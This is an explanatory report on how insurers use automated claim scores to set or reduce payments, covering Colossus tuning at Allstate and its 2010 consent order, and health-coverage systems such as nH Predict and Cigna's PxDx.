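# Automated risk scoring that reduces insurance payouts: who defines the decision logic and how it is audited

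## What is a claim score, and where does it act on a payment?

An insurance claim is a request for money, or for a service such as medical treatment, under an insurance policy. The insurer has to find out what happened, decide whether the policy covers it and work out how much it owes. Traditionally, an adjuster did this work and negotiated or set the payment, relying on the claim file and experience. Private insurers and public insurance schemes now use software for parts of this work.

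A claim score is any number, range or category that software assigns to a claim and that influences whether, when or how much the insurer pays. Examples include an estimate of $9,000 for a neck injury, a forecast of 16 days in a nursing facility, a fraud rating of 83 out of 100, and the label "eligible for automatic payment".

### One claim from notice to appeal

Suppose a van hits the back of a car at a traffic light. The crash crushes the car's trunk, and the car's driver has neck pain that gets worse over the following week. She claims for both the damage and the injury against the van owner's insurer.

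The driver's first call is the notice of loss. The insurer opens a file, sets aside a reserve (the sum it expects the claim to cost) and picks someone to handle it. Software can already score the claim at this point. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the coordinating body for US state insurance regulators, is drafting a questionnaire about AI for its members to send to insurers. The NAIC (2026) lists claim assignment, triage, fast-tracking and the reserving of individual claims among the uses of models in claims. Depending on how the software labels her claim, the driver might get a check for the trunk within days or have her file sent to an injury specialist.

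During the investigation, the adjuster collects photographs, the police report, medical records and statements. Fraud models typically run at this stage. A high score can send the file to a special investigation unit, which may ask for more records and interviews, and the payment is delayed in the meantime.

The insurer then makes the coverage decision. It checks whether the van's policy was in force, whether the policy excludes this use of the van, and whether the van's driver was at fault. In health insurance, this decision often comes before the treatment, through prior authorization, which is the insurer's approval that the patient or doctor must obtain for the plan to cover the treatment. A decision to deny, reduce or end coverage is called an adverse determination.

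Next, the insurer values the claim. Software can estimate the repair cost from photographs or, if the car is a write-off, the car's value before the crash. For the neck injury, a program such as Colossus, which auto insurers have used, calculates a sum of money from the diagnosis and treatment. The adjuster then makes an offer and bargains, with varying freedom to depart from the software's figure.

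If the driver finds the offer too low, she can complain to the state regulator or sue. A homeowner can often request an appraisal, in which each side names an appraiser, and a patient can usually appeal within the insurer and then to an outside reviewer. Insurers use scores at this stage too. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023), which summarizes the NAIC's survey of home insurers, lists litigation among the uses of claims models. An insurer could use the predicted chance of a lawsuit to bring in counsel early or decide how firmly to hold to its offer.

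### What a score estimates

Some scores estimate the monetary value of a loss. Auto and home insurers use models to analyze accident images and estimate final settlement amounts, according to the NAIC's public overview *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the insurer pays the estimated amount, an estimate that is 10% too low makes the payment 10% too low.

Other scores estimate how much care a patient needs, in days, visits or hours. The best-known example is nH Predict, which forecasts how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay. If coverage ends on day 16, the patient has to pay for care from day 17, even though the score contains no dollar figure.

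A fraud score estimates how likely a claim is to be dishonest, or how closely it resembles claims that investigators previously found suspicious. It does not estimate what the claim is worth if it is honest. A high score can lead the insurer to refer the claim for investigation, delay payment or sometimes refuse it, while a low score can speed payment up. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026), a review of the NAIC's surveys, found insurers using fraud models both to refer claims for investigation and to select low-risk claims for fast-tracking.

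The last kind of score estimates whether a claim is fit for automatic approval or denial, which roughly means whether a person needs to review it. Insurers treat approval and denial very differently. In the NAIC's survey of health insurers, led by Pennsylvania insurance commissioner Michael Humphreys, 52 companies in the market for individual policies were using, planning or exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, and nine to deny them (Humphreys, 2025, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*). That is some comfort to patients, but a request that fails automatic approval still has to wait for a person, and the patient may never learn why.

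### Score, threshold and action

The same score can speed up a payment or reduce it, depending on how the insurer uses it. For example, an insurer might use a fraud model that rates claims from 0 to 100. It pays claims below 20 within a day, sends those above 80 to investigators and leaves the rest to its adjusters. A driver's claim that scores 75 would go to an adjuster. If the insurer lowered the threshold for investigation from 80 to 70, her claim would go to investigators, even though neither the claim nor the model had changed. Another insurer might use the same model only to fast-track claims, in which case a score of 75 would just exclude her from quick payment.

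A value score can affect a payment without any threshold. Suppose the software returns a range of $8,000 to $12,000 for the neck injury. One insurer tells its adjusters to open at $8,000 and to get a manager's signature for anything above $12,000. Another gives its adjusters the range as a check on their own figure. Two people with identical injuries and scores could receive payments that differ by thousands of dollars.

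"Decision logic" means everything that turns the facts of a claim into an outcome: the inputs, the rules or learned weights, the thresholds, and the instructions that staff follow. Testing only the model's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether claimants get what the insurer owes them, because staff can have bad instructions for using an accurate score. An override is a human decision that departs from what the score recommends.

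The NAIC draft distinguishes three roles a system can play in a decision. Automation involves no human intervention. Augmentation means that the system suggests an answer to a human who decides. Support means that it provides information without suggesting a decision. Gaffney reported that in the home survey, over 60% of the models for triage augmented human decisions, and over 60% of those that estimated losses from images only supported them. It is questionable how much the distinction between augmentation and support protects a claimant. A repair estimate may count as information, but a busy adjuster may well start from that number and stay close to it.

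### Rules, predictions, text and agents

Some systems that produce or shape these scores are rule-based. They follow instructions that people wrote in advance, such as "if treatment lasted more than 90 days, add four points". The same facts always give the same result, and someone with access to the rules can trace it. The NAIC's full health survey report contrasts these pre-determined procedures with machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data without anyone programming the result.

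According to NAIC minutes, on August 13, 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, defined three more terms for the NAIC's working group on AI. Predictive AI uses data to score, rank, classify or flag something, usually to support a decision inside a well-defined process. Claims triage was one of his examples. Generative AI creates new content, such as a summary of a document, and its output can sound confident when it is wrong. Agentic AI works through a series of steps toward a goal and can look things up, update a system or route work.

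Most claim scores come from rules or predictive models. Generative systems tend to act a step earlier, such as when they summarize medical records. If a generated summary of the driver's records leaves out the numbness in her hand, the person or system valuing her injury will treat it as milder than it is. An agentic system could in principle handle the claim from notice to payment, and Imsirovic put routing and paying claims among the uses that need the tightest controls. He also said agentic AI was mostly in early pilots, and that the deployments he saw were mostly in lower-stakes roles such as answering common questions.

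His more useful point for claimants was that these labels do not indicate how much is at stake. A plain predictive model that sets payments can do more harm than an agent that processes small policy changes. Insurers and regulators disagree over which systems need scrutiny. In July 2026 the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, asked the NAIC to exclude rule-based models and fixed formulas from its definition of an AI system. It also asked the NAIC to leave generalized linear models, which are statistical formulas that combine weighted factors, out of the questionnaire, arguing that they are transparent and already covered by existing oversight. The NAIC's next draft still included them. Transparency mainly helps people who can see the formula, and a simple table of points can lower a payment just as a neural network can.

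### How claims scoring differs from pricing

Insurers also score people when they price policies, sometimes with the same data and the same kinds of model, but for a different purpose. They base a price on a forecast of what a group, such as similar drivers, will cost on average over the coming year. A factor is justified if it predicts losses, within the limits of state law.

By the time of a claim, the policyholder has paid the premium and the loss has happened, and what the insurer owes depends on the facts of the loss and the terms of the policy. In a liability claim like the driver's, the insurer has promised to pay whatever the van's owner is legally liable for, up to a limit. The driver never chose that insurer or paid it anything. A model might predict quite accurately that people without lawyers settle for less, but the insurer could use that only to estimate what it could settle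 for, not what it owes.

The claimant is also in a weaker position than the customer, because a customer who dislikes a quote can try another company, but a claimant can't change insurers after the crash. Regulators also look at pricing more closely in advance. Fewer home insurers used the more advanced models in setting rates (35% of respondents) than in claims (54%), and Gaffney thought the transparency that state insurance departments require might explain why advanced models were scarce in rating. Claims methods more often come to light afterwards, through complaints, examinations and lawsuits. Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026) stress in *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation*, a briefing for the NAIC, that existing state insurance laws apply whether a human or an algorithm makes the decision.

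### How widely insurers use these systems, and why

The best counts come from the NAIC's surveys of larger insurers, each of which covers one line of business. Hilton (2023), in *NAIC survey*, gives the current use in claims for auto insurers, Gaffney gives it for home insurers, and the NAIC's full report gives it for health insurers. Cole and colleagues also include companies that were still planning or exploring it.

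| Line of business | Report published | Insurers responding | Using AI in claims | Using, planning or exploring it in claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | December 2022 | 193 | 135 (70%) | 155 (80%) |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 54% | 117 (60%) |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 31 (33%) | 50 (54%) |

A fourth survey found that 58% of 161 life insurers were using, planning to use or exploring AI somewhere in their business, but it produced no comparable count for claims.

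The rows do not support a ranking. The auto survey dates from 2021, whereas the NAIC (2025) ran the health survey from November 2024 to January 2025. InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* reports that Humphreys acknowledged that this gap skews the comparison. The health row also covers only claims adjudication, while 42 health insurers had AI in production for fraud detection, 42 for managing the use and quality of care, and 18 for prior authorization.

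Definitions matter even more, because the surveys left out some types of model. The auto and home surveys excluded generalized linear models. The health survey included them but excluded scorecards that map a person's characteristics to a decision by fixed rules. Older scoring tools are often of these types, so the share of insurers that use some kind of claim score is probably higher than the table shows.

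The use of models in claims also varied by line of insurance. Among auto insurers, Hilton reports, 96 used them as an information resource for adjusters, 58 to assign claims, 55 to evaluate images of losses and 50 to determine settlement amounts. Nine used them to approve claims and none to deny claims. Only two home insurers used models to determine settlement amounts. The absence of automated denials is weak evidence about underpayment, because a model that sets the settlement amount can reduce a payment without anyone denying the claim. Insurers reported all of this themselves, although the states that ran the health survey had agreed not to use the answers to judge compliance, which removed one reason for insurers to slant their answers.

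More recent surveys are broader and cover claims in less detail. AM Best surveyed about 150 insurers and managing general agents (firms that underwrite on insurers' behalf) in November 2025. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that claims was among the areas where live use of AI was most evident, but that only about one in five respondents called their use advanced. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, covered 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage.

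Insurers do this for fairly ordinary reasons. Imsirovic lists lower expenses, faster processing, efficient and consistent claims handling, and fraud control among the things that well-governed AI may support. Faster processing also helps claimants, at least those whose claims are approved. The evidence on cost is modest so far. In AM Best's survey, 49% of respondents noted a small improvement in efficiency across the whole business, and 10% noted a significant one. Only 13% felt very confident that they could measure the return on their spending.

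Of the reasons for using a program to score claims, consistency most directly affects what a claimant receives. Two adjusters can value the same neck injury very differently, but a program will give them both the same figure. If that figure is too low, everyone with that injury starts from the same shortfall.

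## How does injury-valuation software set an offer?

The best-documented program for valuing injuries is Colossus, which Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) licensed to auto insurers. It began in Australia in the 1980s. *Insider tells how some insurance companies rig the system* (Bartelme, 2012) describes a government-chartered insurer whose claim costs were growing by 14% a year and whose payments for similar claims varied by more than 80%. A software company studied how the insurer's best adjusters made decisions and wrote a program to imitate them. Within a few years, payments for similar claims were more consistent and costs had stopped rising. American insurers had reason to want both results, and much of the argument over Colossus is about whether they licensed it to make payments consistent or to control costs.

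Most public detail about the program comes from a 2010 agreement between Allstate, one of the largest US auto insurers, and state regulators who had examined its claims handling. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) contains the full text.

### From medical records to a range

Colossus is a rule-based program with about 600 injury profiles and about 10,000 rules. The adjuster reads the medical records, chooses the profiles that match the injuries and answers prompts about treatment, results and prognosis. *Low Ball*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America (Romano and Hunter, 2012), lists many of the entries, including visits to each kind of specialist, medication, tests, hospital admissions, gaps in treatment and a code for the final prognosis.

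The rules convert these entries into trauma severity points, which measure how bad the injury is and run from zero to hundreds of thousands for the most serious injuries. A curve then converts the points into a dollar range for general damages, which are compensation for pain, suffering and other harm that doesn't come with a bill. The curve varies by location. In 2010 Allstate had 119 tuning regions, at least one per state, and it generally split a state when settlements of similar claims within it differed by more than 10%.

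The adjuster enters the rest by hand, including special damages (medical bills, lost wages and other out-of-pocket costs), the claimant's share of the blame (comparative negligence) and offsets (sums the insurer deducts). Colossus uses these figures in its arithmetic but does not assess them. Suppose the curve gives $8,000 at the top of the range for the neck injury of the driver whose car the van hit. The adjuster enters $4,000 in medical bills and lost wages, blames her for 10% of the crash because a brake light was out, and enters a $500 offset for money the insurer has already advanced. The total of $12,000 falls to $10,800 after the 10% reduction, and then to $10,300 after the offset.

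According to Romano and Hunter, the low end of the range is usually 20% below the high end. In *Kosierowski v. Allstate*, a 1999 federal case in Pennsylvania, the first Colossus evaluation gave a range of $11,624 to $13,824, a gap of about 16%. Claims Journal's *When Using Colossus Independent Judgment Is a Must* (2013), which mentions the case, lists factors the program cannot account for, including the reputation of the claimant's lawyer and aggravated liability, meaning conduct worse than ordinary carelessness, such as drunk driving.

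After the program produced a figure at Allstate, an experienced employee called an Evaluation Consultant reviewed the file and set an Evaluation Range in consultation with the adjuster. The adjuster then negotiated within that range unless new information pointed to a different value. Allstate resolved over 90% of its Colossus claims within the Evaluation Range, but this doesn't show how closely payments followed the software, because the consultant's range could differ from the program's.

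### Tuning and the payment rate

The rules assign severity points to an injury, and the insurer sets the dollar value of those points by tuning the program. When an insurer first installs Colossus, its experienced adjusters agree on values for a set of hypothetical claims, which set the first curve relating points to dollars. The insurer then runs a sample of its settled claims through the program and compares the recommendations with what it paid. After that, it retunes periodically by mapping recent settlements onto the severity points. Allstate did so about every 12 to 18 months. CSC usually helped with the analysis, but its contracts left the decision to the insurer.

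The central measure is the payment rate:

payment rate = amount the insurer paid ÷ high-end value from Colossus

At a payment rate of 1.00, past payments match the top of the range on average. Suppose injuries of a certain severity have been settling at $10,000, and the insurer tunes the program to a payment rate of 1.25. The top of the range becomes $10,000 ÷ 1.25 = $8,000, and the bottom, 20% lower, becomes $6,400. An adjuster who enters every fact correctly and settles at the top of the range now pays $2,000 less than before, although no rule or injury code has changed. This kind of tuning is Romano and Hunter's main example of manipulation.

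Even a rate of 1.00 favors the insurer somewhat, because it sets the top of the range at the old average payment. An adjuster who stays inside the range pays that average or less.

Mark Romano, the report's main author, had been Allstate's top Colossus expert, responsible for tuning the software at Allstate and at Encompass, the personal insurance division that Allstate bought from CNA in 1999. He told Bartelme that replacing CNA's tuning with Allstate's method cut payments by 57% around Charleston, South Carolina, and by 18% in the rest of the state. He said he had met his goal of saving $33 million at Encompass over three years. Allstate did not dispute this account, but replied that regulators had examined its tuning methods and found no violations of state law.

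Romano is not a neutral witness. Yerak reports in *Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts* that he had sued Allstate over his medical leave and, by his own account, settled for a nominal amount. But he was describing his own conduct, and other evidence supports his account. Rob Dietz, an adjuster for Farmers Insurance near Seattle, told Bartelme that he and his colleagues had worked out fair values for a sample of claims, and that a facilitator then said the ranges would be cut by 20%. Romano and Hunter also quote an Allstate memo from court records, according to which "Colossus was tuned about 20% less" than the company's regional offices had averaged. The memo is the strongest evidence of the three because it came from Allstate, but Romano and Hunter give no date for it, and it doesn't show whether the earlier averages were fair.

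### Choosing the claims and the codes

An insurer can also lower values by choosing which claims it uses to tune the software. It has to remove some, because unusual settlements distort the curve. Romano and Hunter warn that it can use this step to leave out jury verdicts and other costly claims, so that injuries look cheaper than they are. They would keep the verdicts because they consider them the ultimate reflection of what a claim is worth. Verdicts are among the few values in the data that the insurer did not negotiate, although claims that reach a jury are not typical. The tuning software also lets the insurer drag the line on the graph to the values it wants.

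Other methods lower the offer on individual files. In one of the report's examples, a radiologist finds a herniated disc in the neck and the treating specialist agrees. The adjuster, trained to look for evidence that the disc is compressing the spine, finds none and enters a soft-tissue injury instead. In another, the records suggest that the patient will need more treatment, but the adjuster picks the prognosis code for a resolved complaint. Insurers can also forbid adjusters to enter likely future visits or permanent impairment ratings. Finding the claimant 10% to blame reduces a recommendation of $10,000 to $9,000, and she can't dispute that finding if nobody has told her about it.

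The insurer can also use a program such as Mitchell DecisionPoint to reduce the medical bills before they reach Colossus. In a Colorado case reported by Claims Journal (2020), Austin Benson argued that Allstate's use of this program broke a state rule requiring insurers to pay the full cost of covered treatment, without network discounts. Judge Kathleen Tafoya refused to rule for him before trial because she found no evidence that using the program as part of an evaluation was unreasonable in itself. That finding does not settle whether Allstate paid Benson enough.

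Romano and Hunter think regulators are less likely to notice this kind of reduction than a lowered curve. That seems right, since each entry can pass for an adjuster's judgment about one patient. Adjusters can also choose entries that raise a value. The Insurance Services Office, which sold a rival program, told potential clients that Colossus saved about 20% in pilots but only 1% to 7% later, because adjusters learned which answers produced the amount they needed to settle. It was trying to win CSC's customers, so it had a reason to exaggerate the decline.

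### Savings or consistency

In 1993 and 1994 Allstate redesigned its claims process with the consulting firm McKinsey, after data showed its injury payments rising faster than inflation, medical prices and the industry's payments. The project, called Claims Core Process Redesign, also created the Evaluation Consultants. Romano and Hunter say McKinsey was central to convincing Allstate to adopt Colossus, but the regulators found that Allstate had begun evaluating Colossus separately, at about the time the redesign started.

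McKinsey's slides became notorious after Allstate released them in 2008, when Florida's regulators threatened to stop it from writing new auto policies. One slide listed claimants among those who would be worse off, with the conclusion "Allstate gains, others must lose." Another, according to Bartelme, set out a plan to pay people without lawyers within 180 days and delay the remaining 10% of claims for three to five years. Allstate said the material was part of a careful, fact-based analysis that helped it evaluate claims more promptly and consistently. Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, called the idea that these documents had steered the whole industry "bizarre."

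Among CSC's own documents, Romano and Hunter found a slide that put average savings at 19.8% and a 1996 manual that listed "desired projected savings" among the reasons for a tuning decision. A guide for CSC's consultants suggested replacing the word "savings" with a vaguer one, such as "consistency". In a 2005 internal email, the writer doubted that clients had spent millions of dollars "just to get consistent".

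These papers came from a class action that began with Georgia Hensley, an Encompass customer who broke facial bones and injured her spine in a crash. Encompass offered her $1,000. The case ended in settlements, which Romano and Hunter put at over $400 million, without a ruling on whether the savings were underpayments.

A saving shows only that the insurer is paying less than before, so lower payments could be correct if it had been paying too much. Robert Detlefsen of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies made this argument in comments to PropertyCasualty360 (2012). He called the Federation's report speculation and hearsay about a single company, and cited Insurance Research Council research that auto insurers routinely overpay injury claims because of fraud and padding. The Federation answered that insurers should have to prove there was a problem with payouts before using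 software to fix it. Detlefsen's point has some merit, but fraud justifies lower payments only on suspect claims, and a curve set 20% lower reduces payments on honest claims by the same proportion.

Insurers pointed out that injury payouts had risen over the previous 10 to 15 years. The Federation attributed much of the rise to medical costs and said insurers were holding down payments for pain and suffering, which they can control more easily. The average payout could therefore rise even while pain and suffering payments fell.

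### The 2009–2010 examination

In March 2009 the insurance regulators of Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York opened a market conduct examination of Allstate, an inspection of how it treated its customers. It was the first such multi-state examination of a national insurer to target claims software. A contractor, INS Regulatory Insurance Services, was to review Allstate's practices since the mid-1990s, then analyze its claims data, and then read individual claim files if the lead regulators thought that necessary.

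In the first two phases, the contractor worked more than 8,500 hours, reviewed more than a million pages and interviewed more than 40 current and former Allstate claims employees. Allstate supplied data on nearly two million injury claims, covering every claim on which it had used Colossus since 1995 and every injury claim it had paid and closed in 2008. CSC demonstrated Colossus. The lead regulators then decided they did not need to review individual files, and the third phase never took place.

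They "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims", and found no evidence of improprieties in any particular tuning or selection of claims. They also found no evidence of a rule requiring staff to settle within a range of the Colossus value. They did find a need for stronger management oversight, so that staff in every region would use the same criteria to choose claims for tuning and the same method to decide how many to use.

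Without the files, these findings are weaker than they may seem. Claims data can show how payments compared with recommendations, but not whether an adjuster coded a herniated disc as a soft-tissue injury, because the code in the data is the one the adjuster entered. The agreement contains no finding about the payment of any particular claim. The examiners also had documents from the Hensley lawsuit, but the agreement does not include their assessment of the evidence about savings.

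Claims Journal reported that New York Superintendent James Wrynn publicly said Allstate had failed to tune the software, Colossus, uniformly across its regions, and called the issues serious. His deputy Steve Nachman told Hemenway, a trade reporter, that Colossus had been a "black box to regulators", and that Allstate's use of it did not always account for regional differences or reflect recently settled claims. Both repeated that they had found no systemic underpayment.

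### What Allstate agreed to change

Allstate admitted no fault. It agreed to tell injury claimants that it might use Colossus, to put its main injury-claims practices in a single manual, and to record its reasons whenever it declined an update from CSC. It also promised not to require settlements based solely on the value Colossus calculated, and not to reward staff for settling above or below that value.

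Exhibit D of the agreement sets out the tuning procedure. Allstate's head office starts with all the Colossus claims closed since the last tuning. It drops several kinds, including claims that had no payment, were paid no more than the special damages, involved a claimant who shared the blame, included large amounts for scarring, or reached the policy limit. It then removes statistical outliers. Staff review any remaining claim that Allstate paid at least 50% above or below the Colossus high value, and may remove it only if something outside the program significantly influenced the payment. A manager rechecks at least 10% of these removals and picks a sample large enough for 95% confidence in each region.

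Allstate aims for a payment rate as close to 1.00 as possible, with no more than half of the payments above the recommendation. It generally adjusts the curve if the rate is below 0.98 or above 1.02. If a region goes through two tunings without a change, head office orders a review of how staff there evaluate claims.

These exclusions remove very low payments as well as high ones, which partly addresses the complaint about selective samples. Jury verdicts are not on the list, although a large one could still be excluded for reaching the policy limit or being an outlier. The target is a bigger weakness, because the software's recommendations can influence the payments used to check them. In the earlier example, if adjusters had kept paying $10,000 against a recommendation of $8,000, the rate would have been 1.25 and Allstate would have raised the curve. If they had paid the recommended $8,000,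 the rate would have been 1.00 and the procedure would have led to no correction.

Under Exhibit E, Allstate's internal auditors check that staff used the right evaluation tool and entered data accurately, that the Evaluation Consultants did their reviews, and that tuning followed the guidelines. Their reports go to company executives. The lead regulators were also to review Allstate's compliance each year, at the company's expense, until the agreement expired at the end of 2015. If they found a material failure, Allstate had 30 days to correct it.

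Allstate also paid $10 million, none of which went to claimants. The agreement set the money up as a fund for regulators to train examiners in reviewing claims software, though Bartelme and others have called it a fine. Each lead state received $50,000 for expenses, and the signatory states divided the other $9.8 million according to Allstate's auto premiums. Some of the money may not have paid for training. Hemenway reported that states unable to earmark their share would put it into general funds, and South Carolina's $235,166 went into that state's general fund.

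### Objections to the examination

Romano and Hunter's most serious objection is that the agreement doesn't mention any review of Allstate's data-entry practices. Exhibit E partly addresses this for the future, but Allstate does the checking itself. Romano and Hunter also wanted claimants to receive the "consultation", the printout that shows the adjuster's entries and the resulting range. The driver will learn from the notice Allstate agreed to send that a program may value her injury, but she still can't see whether the adjuster entered the right injury. The ban on incentives covers adjusters and Evaluation Consultants but not their superiors. Romano said his own pay at head office had depended partly on how much claims cost.

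The examiners never interviewed Romano, which is hard to defend because he ran the tuning they were investigating. He said he had contacted one of them himself and was told it was too late to use his information.

In a letter to the NAIC, the Consumer Federation of America (2014) added that the effects of tuning accumulate. Even a better tuning procedure starts from the existing curve, so past reductions remain unless the insurer reinstalls the program and sets new benchmarks. The Federation also urged the NAIC to consider a model law banning the use of such software, arguing that people experience pain differently and that nobody's compensation should depend on what strangers received. That argument goes too far, since an adjuster without a computer also values pain by comparing it with earlier cases.

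The Consumer Federation of America's undated consumer alert, *Some Auto Insurers May Be Underpaying Bodily Injury Claims*, criticizes the secrecy of the examination. The signatory states agreed to keep the examination materials confidential and to have the contractor hand them to Illinois. According to the alert, Exhibit D was clearly meant to fix problems that the regulators said they had not found. But the alert wrongly claims that adjusters still had to negotiate from the range that Colossus generated. The agreement refers instead to the consultant's Evaluation Range.

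The regulators defended the software as well as their findings. "As a concept, there is nothing wrong with using this software," Nachman said. "You just have to do it right." The Wall Street Journal's *Auto Insurers Criticized for Using Injury-Evaluation Database* quoted a CSC statement that the software "can help bring fairness and consistency" to evaluating claims. Allstate told Bartelme that the investigation justified the continued use of tuning criteria it had applied for more than 15 years. Allstate's defense is consistent with Romano and Hunter's complaint that the new requirements had no real effect on how the company tuned the program.

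### Use today

It is unclear how many insurers still use Colossus. Bartelme reported in 2012 that 20% of the 30 largest US insurers used it, which would be six. The Federation's alert names 24 users, including Allstate, Nationwide and USAA, and links GEICO, Progressive and Liberty Mutual with rival programs. These lists are too old to show which software any of these companies uses now.

BARBRI, which trains lawyers, advertised a 2022 course on getting higher offers from insurers by claiming that more than 70% of insurers use Colossus or similar software, but it gave no source. CSC became part of DXC Technology in 2017. DXC still offers bodily injury evaluation as part of its claims platform, but that doesn't show how many insurers use it. The NAIC's auto survey doesn't establish the number either, because insurers may not have counted a rule-based program like Colossus in their answers.

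## How do health insurers use predictions to refuse or end coverage?

Colossus reduces a payment by valuing the injury lower. In health insurance, software more often affects whether the insurer pays for a treatment at all, or how many days it covers.

Much of the evidence comes from Medicare, the US federal health program for people aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member, and they must cover at least the same basic care, so an insurer keeps more of the money if it spends less on care. Care after a hospital stay, known as post-acute care, offers some of the largest savings. According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy,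 cost about $14,650 in 2022, while thirty days of home visits cost about $1,907.

Most of the public argument concerns four systems, which use software for different tasks:

| System | Who runs it | What the software does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | naviHealth, for Medicare Advantage insurers | Predicts how long a patient will need care | After a hospital stay |
| PxDx | Cigna | Matches the procedure on a bill with the diagnosis | After treatment |
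| "The dial" | EviCore, for more than 100 insurers | Selects requests for human review | Before treatment |
| WISeR | Contractors for traditional Medicare in six states | Recommends approval or denial | Before treatment or before payment |

In each case, a clinician must, at least formally, approve a denial on medical grounds. This requirement protects patients only if the clinician looks at the file and is free to disagree with the software.

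### nH Predict: from forecast to end date

naviHealth manages post-acute care for insurers. UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary UnitedHealthcare is the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought it in 2020. The most detailed account of how nH Predict works comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, so it is an allegation. As The Hospitalist summarizes the complaint, the program takes a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, compares her with a database of 6 million patients, and estimates a length of stay and a target discharge date.

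Suppose an 80-year-old who lives alone has broken her hip, and similar patients stayed in a nursing facility for 17 days on average. Her family and the facility can use that average to plan her return home. It is a poor guide to when coverage should end, because many of those patients needed longer. If an insurer stopped paying for everyone on day 17, such patients would lose coverage while they still needed care, even though the forecast was accurate for the group.

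*STAT's "Denied by AI" series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), by the Association of Health Care Journalists, describes reporting by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site. They found that naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the forecast number of days, and later narrowed the target to 1%, which is about four hours on a 17-day forecast.

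The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* page calls this an overall target, which would allow some variation between patients. A case manager with 20 patients like the one above would have 340 forecast days and a combined margin of 3.4 days. If one patient stayed an extra week, others would have to leave early for the manager to meet the target. Ross and Herman also reported that employees who strayed from the forecasts risked losing their jobs, and that naviHealth's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when staff argued that a patient needed more time.

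UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company bases those decisions on the terms of the member's plan and on criteria from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the tool helps patients and facilities plan for discharge, and that its predictions of length of stay "are estimates only."

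That seems to conflict with the records of at least one patient, Walter, for whom nH Predict forecast 16.6 days. Ross and Herman found that a naviHealth medical director cited this forecast when asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The payment denial came two days later. The Senate subcommittee also obtained a naviHealth document with the same 16.6-day forecast, for a patient who entered a facility in June 2019 and whose lawyer said the denial came on day 17. That patient is probably Walter, so the document shouldn't count as a second case. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth.

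It is less clear whether nH Predict also influences who gets into a facility. Notes under a slide in a January 2022 UnitedHealthcare presentation describe a naviHealth coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient is still in the hospital "to determine optimal" placement, then issuing an authorization. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it suggested the algorithm decided admissions. The subcommittee could not establish who wrote the notes or who they were for.

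UnitedHealth's denial may be literally true. A doctor can make the coverage decision and cite Medicare's criteria, while the forecast influences when the file reaches that doctor and the target influences how hard staff push to end coverage. A judge has let breach-of-contract claims in the lawsuit proceed, and the case may show more about how the forecast and the target worked together.

### PxDx: denials in batches

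PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis," is a list of tests and procedures, each with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. The system compares the codes on a doctor's bill with this list and doesn't forecast anything. If the codes match, it can approve the claim automatically. Otherwise, it sends the claim to a Cigna medical director, a doctor the company employs to review claims.

In an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, former Cigna doctors said they signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said. Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that average speed.

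The records include a spreadsheet with the number of PxDx cases each medical director handled. Former Cigna doctors said these were all denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Nobody outside the company knows how many claims the system approved in the same period, so the share it refused is unknown.

PxDx saved Cigna money partly by making denials cheaper. Former executives said that reviewing and refusing a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small bills. PxDx removed most of that cost. In 2014, Cigna was paying for every nerve damage test without review, and it considered adding the test to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test, although its staff expected the change to "create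 a negative customer experience."

Patients can appeal a PxDx denial, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

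Cigna disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payment for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. *InsuranceNewsNet's Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes the company as saying that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm." Cigna also said that the review takes place after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care, and that most patients face no extra cost when Cigna refuses a claim.

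Cigna's list of permitted pairs is decision logic that Cigna wrote, and whether it counts as an algorithm matters little to the patient. The argument about speed has some force for claims that would otherwise have waited for a reviewer. It doesn't explain why Cigna listed the nerve test, because Cigna was already paying for that test without review, and listing it could only add refusals.

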